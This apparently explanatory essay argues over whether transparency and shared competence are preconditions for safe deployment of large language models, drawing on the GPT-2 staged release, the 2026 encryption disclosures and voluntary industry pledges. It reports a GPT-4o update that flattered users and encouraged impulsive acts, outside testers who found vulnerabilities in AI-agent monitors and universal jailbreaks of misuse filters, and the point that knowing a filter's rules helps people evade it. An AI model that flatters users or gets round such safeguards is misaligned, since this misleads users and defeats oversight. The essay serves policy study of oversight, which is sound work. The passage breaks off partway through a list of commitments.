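# Transparency and shared competence as preconditions for the safe deployment of large language models

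## The argument for openness and shared skill

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write prose and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies and groups that train these models are called developers, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the largest. Many developers, researchers and lawmakers hold that a developer can deploy a powerful model safely only under two conditions. The first is transparency, which means that people outside the developer must have enough information to judge how it built, tested and safeguarded the model, and how people use it. The second is shared competence, which means that outside researchers and users, as well as the developer's own staff, must know how to test models, build on them and use them safely.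 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs endorsed parts of this view in a joint statement in 2022.

Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable of their time. Laws usually define them by the amount of computation used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any system no more than a year behind the best.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes how developers build a model. They first collect text from across the internet and clean it. They then pre-train the model on this text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training shapes the model's behaviour by teaching it to imitate good examples, then rewarding answers that people prefer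 and penalising the others. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Then they build the model into a product, with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests or replies. Training a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it, and much of the knowledge required stays inside them.

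Any one safeguard may fail, so developers layer them, applying some during training, some while the product runs and some in monitoring afterwards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy "defence-in-depth". To know how safe a model is, an outsider has to judge all the layers together, but can usually see only the outermost one.

A developer may use a model within the company, which is called internal deployment, long before the public sees it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) are most concerned with models that do privileged work, such as writing the code that trains the next model, generating its training data or running its safety tests. A fault in such a model could pass into later models and would stay out of public view. When a public product misbehaves, customers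 and journalists notice and the company often responds; *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use comes with no such outside pressure.

Developers release models externally in two main ways. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and sell access through a chat product or an interface that other companies' software can call, or it can let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Downloadable weights give outside researchers far more to examine, but the developer cannot withdraw them, whereas it can alter or withdraw a model it hosts. Some developers choose staged release, in which they make a model available in steps, by size or by group of users, and study the effects in between.

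System cards, safety frameworks and incident reports all contribute to openness about language models. A system card, also called a model card, is published with a model and describes its tests, known weaknesses and safeguards. The card for Claude Mythos Preview covers training data, repeated evaluations, outside testing and the decision about release. Anthropic published the card even though it had decided against general release and was giving the model only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An incident report explains what went wrong.

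A reader needs all three documents, because they bear on one another. On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in its card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5. The summary had mistakenly rated the "alignment risk" (the danger that the model itself acts against its makers' intentions) as "low", while the body of the card rated it "very low". In the card for version 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which it had discussed in a separate risk report in August. Anyone who read only the earlier card would now have the wrong rating.

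### Who discloses what to whom

Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, define transparency as enabling the relevant people to form "an appropriate understanding" of what a model can and cannot do, how it works, and how to use or control its output. By this definition, publishing something that nobody can follow is not transparency. Whether a developer is transparent also depends on the group, since a developer can be open with one group and closed to another, and the groups want different things.

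Outside researchers want to know the exact conditions of a test so they can repeat it, and they want access to the model. Liao and Vaughan note that outsiders can often only give a commercial model inputs and observe its outputs, which may not be enough. They also note that most developers published little or nothing about training data.

A company that builds an application or agent on someone else's model wants to know whether the model suits a particular job and whether its behavior will change, because the developer's updates go straight into the product. Liao and Vaughan give the example of a search engine that uses a language model. Its engineers can use the developer's test results to plan, but they will adapt the model further, and those results do not cover the adapted version. Tests of the original model may be irrelevant to an auditor deciding whether the finished search engine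 meets a standard.

Users have a narrower question, which is whether to believe a particular answer. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called overreliance, and AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to use a system sensibly and judge its output. More information does not reliably help users make that judgment. Liao and Vaughan cite a series of experiments in which explanations made people more inclined to follow wrong advice. In their own study with 30 programmers, they tested two ways of marking doubtful passages in model-written code. Both gave honest information about uncertainty, but only one addressed what the programmers needed to know. Highlighting the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probability brought little benefit, while highlighting the words that a programmer was most likely to change, as predicted from records of earlier sessions, helped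 people work faster.

People who never use a model may also need to understand it, for instance to contest a decision or a false statement about themselves. Rival developers are a harder case, which Liao and Vaughan do not discuss. An account of which safeguards failed could help a rival avoid the same failure. But Charnock and colleagues warn that figures on how a company divides its computing power would expose its research strategy, and that news of a large shift towards internal AI research could push competitors to speed up their own. Regulators need those same figures to see how fast the work is moving. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose giving the public summaries and sharing the sensitive detail with auditors and regulators under confidentiality agreements.

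### The premises

Stated as premises, the argument runs:

1. Some harms escape the developer's own tests and appear only when other people use or examine the model.
2. People outside cannot find these harms without information and access.
3. Information is useless to people who cannot interpret it.
4. So safe deployment needs both transparency and shared competence.

There is good evidence for the first premise, some of it from developers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. Before launch, OpenAI had run automated tests, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with experts and a trial on a small number of users. The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly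 off, but no test measured sycophancy as such, and OpenAI went ahead. It began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025. By Sunday the fault was clear, and on Monday the company started to restore the old version. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, each beneficial alone, had combined badly. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which tends to favour agreeable answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the wider problem as an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests and how they perform in real use.

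The same episode counts against the second premise, at least as it stands. Users noticed that ChatGPT was fawning on them without the help of a system card, and although OpenAI had disclosed very little. The company later conceded that it had not said enough about the changes in its release notes. The premise is stronger for faults that do not show in ordinary conversation. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. They also describe how government testers in Britain and the United States received unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse filters and found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen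 the filters. Both cases are examples of third-party assessment, meaning testing or review by people the developer does not employ, and both depended on access that the public did not have.

As for interpretation, even experienced readers limit what they read. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each new frontier model's system card, admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of a 319-page card. Liao and Vaughan describe designers and analysts who find standard model documentation too technical to use. In one of their earlier experiments, showing people the inner workings of a very simple statistical model made them worse at catching its mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

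Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion does not quite follow, because finding a harm does not remove it. A researcher who discovers a flaw in a model on a company's own computers can report it but must then wait for the company to fix it. Liao and Vaughan observe that information without any means of control leaves people frustrated and can give them a false sense of agency. The argument also requires that whoever can fix a flaw will do so once someone points it out, but its defenders seldom state this premise.

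### A toy calculation

Some arithmetic shows why the two conditions depend on each other. Suppose that n people test a model independently, and that each has probability p of finding a certain flaw. Each misses it with probability 1 − p, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that each tester finds the flaw | 5 testers | 50 testers |
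| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 99% |

Transparency mainly affects p. If the flaw is in something that outsiders can neither see nor try, p is zero, and recruiting more of them does not help. Competence affects both p and n. Better training raises p for existing testers, and teaching the skill to more people raises n. But p is also zero for a tester who cannot interpret what the developer publishes, so full disclosure to an unskilled public leaves the table's top row unchanged.

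The formula comes from software testing. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies of people looking for design faults in programs, and it matched most of the results closely. In one study, three groups with different levels of expertise examined the same telephone banking system. On average, a non-specialist found 22% of the known problems, a usability specialist 41%, and a person with expertise in both usability and telephone systems 60%. At those rates, two people with both kinds of expertise would together find about 84% of the problems, and five non-specialists about 71%. A language model is much more complex than a banking menu, so the percentages will not carry over, but people with more expertise will probably still find more of the problems.

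The same arithmetic applies to people who want to exploit a flaw, since publishing details raises their p too. Some true information is therefore dangerous to spread, and is usually called an information hazard.

The weak point is the assumption that testers find flaws independently. Suppose that half of all flaws are hidden from outsiders, and that each tester finds any other flaw with probability 0.10. A single tester's average chance of finding a flaw is still 0.05, but fifty testers now find a given flaw only about half the time instead of 92% of the time, and a thousand would do no better. Secrecy gives all outsiders the same blind spot. Testers may also share blind spots because they learned the same methods or used the same system card to decide where to look.

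AI models are now commonly used to check other models' work, but they often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimated that the nine together provided about as much information as two independent judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found on one set of multiple-choice tests that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, and that the more accurate models had more of their errors in common.

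For two checkers there is an exact formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider checkers that wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, with a correlation ρ between their errors. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are uncorrelated, both fail together on 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker checker shares all of the better one's errors, the figure is 5%. At a correlation of 0.25, roughly what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the written verdicts of pairs of models, it is 2.1%, about four times the uncorrelated figure. None of these experiments used human testers, whose errors may overlap more or less.

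### Three meanings of "precondition"

People who call transparency and shared competence preconditions of safe deployment may mean that safety is impossible without them, that without them nobody can know a model is safe, or only that both help.

Openness makes safe deployment more likely, but it isn't strictly necessary. A careful developer could publish nothing and admit no outsiders, yet employ fifty able testers, give them full access, listen to them and fix what they find. Nothing in the formula requires testers to work for someone else. If such a company released a model that did no harm, the model would have been safe despite the secrecy. Still, secrecy is a real handicap. Colleagues share training, managers and deadlines, so their blind spots are likely to overlap, and a company in a hurry can overrule the few who have doubts, as OpenAI did with the testers who thought the GPT-4o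 update felt off. Rein's three weeks at Anthropic suggest that even a developer with a serious safety staff misses things that a newcomer finds.

From outside, a careful developer that works in secret looks the same as a careless one that has been lucky so far. An outsider who believes that seven in ten developers are careful has no reason to give this one a better or worse chance than 70 percent. The developer's own assurances should change that estimate very little, since a careless company would offer them too. This is a strong argument for disclosure to somebody, though not necessarily for publication. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone would not be enough, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine the confidential material and publish conclusions, as financial auditors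 do.

Under that arrangement, shared competence would mean that the public has auditors who understand safety tests, and some reason to trust them, without having to understand the tests itself. To support that trust, Brundage and colleagues also ask for disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the companies. Audits would still not provide certainty. Brundage and colleagues grade them on four levels and put the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

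The claim that openness and skill merely help is the easiest of the three to defend and the only one that requires case-by-case measurement. Even this claim can fail, because a disclosure can help attackers more than defenders, and an explanation can make a user too trusting. Liao and Vaughan add that a company can use transparency to shift responsibility to users by publishing a warning that many of them lack the training to understand.

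## Information held back over GPT-2 in 2019 and encryption in 2026

Developers sometimes withhold true and useful information because they expect that publishing it would do more harm than good. OpenAI gave this reason in 2019 when it delayed the release of its language model GPT-2. Anthropic and OpenAI gave a similar reason in December 2026, when they announced that they had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet and would not describe them. OpenAI did not find the harm it had feared from GPT-2 where it was able to look. The case for secrecy over encryption is much stronger, but it supports hiding methods of attack and does little to justify hiding how a company tests and guards its models.

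### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 continued any text a person gave it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word and built it in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only the smallest model. The company withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others, flood social media with abuse and automate spam.

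OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker before telling the public. OpenAI admitted it was unsure the decision was right and that some researchers could already reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many reproduced it at first and give the field time to discuss what such systems might do.

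OpenAI then released the larger models in steps over nine months. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), records the timetable.

| 2019 | Parameters of the model released | Published with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four models, a simple detector and part of the training data |
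| August | 774 million | A first report on the release and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

Between steps, four outside groups studied the larger models. Cornell University examined whether readers believed the models' text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the models, the University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect the text. According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary, partners given access had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could forbid publication only on safety grounds, and the summary mentions no outside arbiter to decide which grounds qualified.

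The Cornell work, by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, had two rounds. In the first, a person picked out the better samples, and 72% of one group of readers judged the machine-written articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, as OpenAI reported in August. In the second, without human selection, each of the three larger models generated 300 stories continuing the first sentence of the same news report about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and a script tidied them up. Two hundred people per model each rated a story for believability, accuracy and clarity, which the researchers combined into a score out of 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some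 suspected "fake news", but none suggested that the story had no human author. These results are based on one news item, so the scores might differ for other subjects.

OpenAI treated the small gap in credibility between the third model and the largest as a reason to release the largest, since it would add little to what a forger could already do. This reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because credibility had risen more from the second model to the third, and OpenAI had already published the third. A developer that compares each model only with its last release can reach a dangerous one through steps that each look small.

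GPT-2's output was hard to detect. OpenAI's first detector could tell human writing from the smallest model's output 88% of the time, but from the largest model's only 74% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The detector it released in November reached about 95%, but OpenAI estimated that a system in real use would need 99.9% or better. To see why, suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and that a detector misjudges 5% of posts of either kind. It catches 95 of the machine-written posts but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about one in six flagged posts is machine-written. With an error rate of 0.1%, about nine in ten are.

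The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on the writings of four kinds of extremist, and the text it produced mostly kept to the intended ideology. A detector from another laboratory missed most of this text but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flags on posts from one account or network could give an investigator reason to look closer.

OpenAI monitored public forums for misuse and found some discussion of it, a few explicit plans and no sign of anyone carrying them out. By November it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals. For most of the period the public had only the weaker models, so it is unclear whether the delay prevented misuse or the largest model would have been harmless anyway. Solaiman and colleagues thought that media attention after the first announcement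 had prompted the discussion on the forums, which is awkward for OpenAI's approach.

### The critics and the copies

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued for releasing GPT-2 in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang distinguished technologies that destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from those that deceive, such as photo editing. Unlike a bomb, a trick loses most of its power once people know that it exists, which Zhang gave as the reason Photoshop did society little damage despite early worry. Zhang concluded that OpenAI should have spread knowledge of GPT-2 as widely as possible. Zhang added that secrecy stops other researchers from checking a company's claims, and that OpenAI's example might end a habit of openness that had benefited the whole field. Zhang would still have accepted a short delay if OpenAI named the release date in advance. A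 reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

Other critics thought the delay was futile. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), posted by the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, estimated that training a copy would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. Two master's students at Brown University then trained a copy and put it online before OpenAI released its own largest model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reported that the students had no earlier experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of computing.

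By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but most of the field voluntarily held back from publishing copies. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided against publishing his after talking to other researchers. OpenAI's delay lasted as long as it did because people chose to respect it. Communication between OpenAI and the groups replicating its model was poor. The Brown team tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers about details of the model, without success, while OpenAI complained that it could learn little about the state of other people's copies.

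### When publication helps attackers

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A bare idea can also be dangerous, because learning that something is possible can be enough to lead a capable person to try it. So can drawing attention to a fact that was already public but that nobody had thought to exploit. The forum talk about GPT-2 fits the last description.

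Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of knowledge are so large. An adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at suppression also learns that the secret is worth having. His most relevant warning for AI companies is that rules restricting information have often served special interests, so outsiders have reason to doubt insiders who insist that their work needs protection from scrutiny.

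*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to decide particular cases by asking how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it, so those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. The help to defenders depends on whether they already had the knowledge, how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how quickly it can spread.

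Flaws in ordinary software score well on most of these criteria. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet, and attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. Physical locks score badly, as a case from 2003 shows. A researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and the only full remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building.

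Shevlane and Dafoe argue that critics of OpenAI applied conclusions from software, where openness usually helps, to a technology that resembles the locks. AI often exploits habits that people need. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone relied on people recognising one another by voice, a habit that nobody can patch. The same objection applies to Zhang's comparison with Photoshop, since readers who learn to distrust fake text may also come to distrust true text. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of openness, including holding laboratories to account.

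Two of their factors, the attackers' chance of finding a weakness alone and the speed of the repair, allow a rough calculation. Let A be the time attackers need to obtain a weakness and D the time defenders need to remove it. The public is exposed for D − A, or not at all if A is longer than D. Publishing everything sets A to zero, at least for attackers who can use what they read. If nothing is published, A stays long, but D may also be long because people do not hurry to repair something they believe is sound. Whoever finds the weakness can also publish a warning without the method. The figures below are invented for illustration.

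| What the finder publishes | Attackers have it after | Defenders finish after | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Nothing | 12 months | 60 months | 48 months |
| A warning only | 9 months | 24 months | 15 months |

The warning speeds attackers up a little, because they now know there is something to find, but it speeds defenders up much more. With other figures, silence would be better. If attackers would have needed 60 months without the warning and 12 with it, the warning would create a year of exposure where there would otherwise have been none.

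### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish a warning. On December 2, 2026, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

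Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves as the companies involved. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer US post-quantum cryptography standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

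They did advise defenders to move quickly to the post-quantum standards. Both companies had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. They have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

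Few people can check what OpenAI and Anthropic say about their unpublished cryptography research. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption was imminent, but readers of the statement have only the companies' word for that. Some outside confirmation came from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which, after a briefing from the US government, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026). Ordinary banks and hospitals still cannot tell which of their systems to replace first. Naming the algorithm would help them decide, but it would also give attackers the most useful clue the companies could provide.

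The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to go further and pause their cryptography research, leaving any additional work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg summarised the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. They defended the research as a way to learn what a model can do before releasing it and to give defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in support.

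*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) had argued the day before that testing cryptography hard makes it strong. Goldwasser, a professor at MIT and co-founder of the encryption company Duality Technologies, wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing legitimate research, because adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she does not think the recent findings show that current encryption is failing, but thinks they make adaptable defences more urgent.

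Bostrom's paper contains the opposing argument that a country with a large lead in military technology may do better to slow down, because its discoveries leak, and the faster it advances, the sooner its rivals follow. The NSA could reason in the same way about attacks on encryption. But the argument works best for weapons that nobody would otherwise have. Anyone can find a weakness in mathematics that people already rely on, and if American researchers stop looking, defenders lose their warning while foreign researchers carry on. Goldwasser's argument is therefore better as long as the findings stay secure, but outsiders cannot judge whether they do.

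### The two episodes compared

GPT-2 was a weak candidate for secrecy insofar as attackers could find the knowledge on their own. OpenAI had published the general method, and anyone with $50,000 and some patience could reproduce the model. The delay could only keep out people with little money or skill, and Solaiman and colleagues themselves expected it to affect mainly "the low and middle ends of the actor distribution".

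Finding the encryption weaknesses seems to have required models that only a few laboratories have, so a thief who obtained the method would gain much more. But two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too. They have not said whether they found the same ones. If they did, others will probably find them too, and if they did not, there may be many more to find.

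The cases also differ in the other factor, the speed of a repair. Convincing fake text was never going to have a complete repair. OpenAI's delay could give time for research on detection and for public education, but there was no date by which society would be ready. Encryption has a known remedy that takes years to install everywhere, so each month of secrecy lets more organisations adopt it before an attack is possible. Secrecy does not protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, which a later attack might still open. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, observed that the world is already replacing its old algorithms, so there could hardly be a better moment for AI to become good at testing the new ones.

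Anthropic's conduct earlier in the year suggests that it decided case by case what to publish and had no general policy of silence. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two new attacks in detail. One was on a proposed digital signature scheme and the other on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers nothing to exploit, and cryptographers could take the results into account before anyone depended on the new scheme.

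### Access for selected defenders

A developer can also withhold the model that makes discoveries, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected partners access so that they could find and repair software flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. This approach suits software because its flaws, unlike fake text, can be repaired, and the repairs can reach users quickly. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use the later Mythos 5.2, while the public gets the same underlying model with stronger safeguards as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). OpenAI took a similar course in September, when it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest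 cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Restricted access has two weaknesses that were visible years ago. The first is that models can leak, and every additional partner makes a leak more likely. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by offering a version on its own computers, and the weights leaked 12 days later. The second is that the developer chooses who gets in, and a tester who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should choose the early testers. The board could also admit organisations that a developer would overlook, such as a small hospital network or a critic.

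### Safety practices and dangerous findings

Neither episode involved much secrecy about safety practices. OpenAI withheld a model in 2019 but published its reasons, its partners' results, the terms of their access and its own doubts. Anthropic published a system card even for Mythos Preview. Critics and regulators learn a good deal from knowing who can stop a release, how many weeks the testers had and whether a company followed its own policy, and this information is almost useless to an attacker.

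Shevlane and Dafoe's factors favour publication here. In an appendix they consider harms caused by a defect in the technology itself, without any malicious user. The main remedy is to correct the technology, which a company can do centrally and fast when the model runs on its own computers. Publication puts pressure on the company, the only party that can make the repair. So the strongest case against publishing everything, which concerns encryption, does little to weaken the argument for transparency about safety practices.

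Deciding what to publish is hard when a document, such as a detailed test report, contains both a safety practice and a dangerous finding. When the Middlebury researchers reported that GPT-2 could imitate extremists, they also named many of the texts they had used and described how they had retrained the model. Other researchers need that procedure to repeat the experiment, but it would also help an extremist more than the result would. A website deciding whether to prepare for machine-written propaganda needs only the result. The risk was small because GPT-2 was a weak model. A developer testing whether a current model can help make a biological weapon can publish the kind of task, the number of attempts, the success rate and the comparison with human experts, and share the prompts and answers only with vetted reviewers. Readers then have to trust someone else's judgment of the test's quality,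 but they can see that it took place and what the developer concluded.

Deciding whether to publish descriptions of safeguards is even harder. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and cryptographers normally publish their designs for that reason. They can do so safely because the security rests on a secret key that each user can change. A filter that blocks dangerous requests has no such key, so anyone who knows exactly what it misses can ask for that. Shevlane and Dafoe note that knowledge of a detection system can help people evade it. They cite the team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, which found that text that had already passed through its detector was harder to detect unless the detector was trained on plenty of the new text.

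OpenAI published its GPT-2 detector while acknowledging that doing so would help some people escape detection. This was reasonable because researchers needed to improve the tool and nobody could yet rely on it alone. Publishing the exact rules of a filter that guards against weapons would be less reasonable. A developer can instead publish what the filter is supposed to block, how often outside testers got past it and whether the developer has fixed the gaps they found, and give the working details to the testers. The British and American government testers who got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse filters had that kind of access. A company can usually also publish an account of a flaw after repairing it in a model it hosts, but it cannot do so for a model with downloadable weights, because old copies remain in use.

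At present, the company usually decides which details are too dangerous to publish, though it may also find them embarrassing or commercially valuable. California's disclosure law, for instance, lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish. In their encryption statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had reported the weaknesses to the government "promptly", but declined to give the exact dates of discovery. There may be good reason to withhold the dates from the public, since they might help an attacker guess which generation of model is needed. But nobody can check whether the companies reported promptly without knowing the dates. An independent auditor could compare them with the date of the report to the government and publish the finding without revealing the dates.

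## The voluntary pledges of 2022 and 2023 and how far companies kept them

A company that decides for itself what to publish can still promise to disclose certain information. In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published joint recommendations for such disclosures. Seven American companies, including OpenAI, made more detailed promises to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined them a year later. Researchers looked for public evidence that the companies had kept the White House promises and found it for about half of the items they checked. In most of the other cases, outsiders cannot tell whether a company broke its promise or kept it without saying so.

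### The joint statement of 2022

OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) contains the three companies' recommendations to anyone who develops or deploys a large language model. The companies arranged the list under three headings, called it preliminary, and expected to change it significantly.

Under the first heading, "Prohibit misuse", the companies advise providers to publish rules that forbid harmful uses such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking a popular movement). The rules should identify fields that need extra scrutiny and ban high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics. Providers should enforce the rules by limiting how many requests a customer can send, filtering content, approving applications before launch and watching for unusual activity. The companies based this advice on their experience of running models on their own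 computers, though they hoped it would help other kinds of provider. Much of the advice cannot work for models with downloadable weights, because anyone who runs their own copy can ignore the limits and remove the filters.

Under "Mitigate unintentional harm", the companies advised providers to evaluate their models thoroughly, reduce bias in training data and use human feedback to discourage unsafe behaviour. Since no precaution removes every risk, providers should also document known weaknesses, such as bias or a tendency to write insecure code, and add safety advice for particular models and uses.

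Under the last heading, "Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders", providers should build teams with varied backgrounds, seek broad input and publish what they learn about safety and misuse. They should also treat the people who review model output well, for instance by letting them opt out of a task.

The statement's items on documenting weaknesses and disclosing lessons concern transparency, and those on use-specific advice, varied teams and broad input concern competence. The advice matters most to companies that build on a model. A company making a medical chatbot can learn from a list of weaknesses that the model invents facts, but it also has to know what to do about that. Apart from this advice, the statement is mostly about the providers' own competence, and it has no item on training users or giving outside researchers access to the models.

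Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the director of a technology project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, expressed support for the recommendations but did not commit to following them. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, praised the statement as a first step. He added that the field needed more detailed norms, that academics and civil society should help write them, and that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

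The statement has no deadlines, no measures of success and no role for outside checkers. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update is a good example of the disclosure the statement recommends. But if OpenAI had kept quiet about the update, critics would have struggled to prove a breach, because the three companies had not said which lessons they would disclose or how soon.

### The eight promises to the White House

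On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. AI21 Labs, the third company behind the 2022 statement, did not join.

The companies promised to:

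1. have staff and outside experts attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
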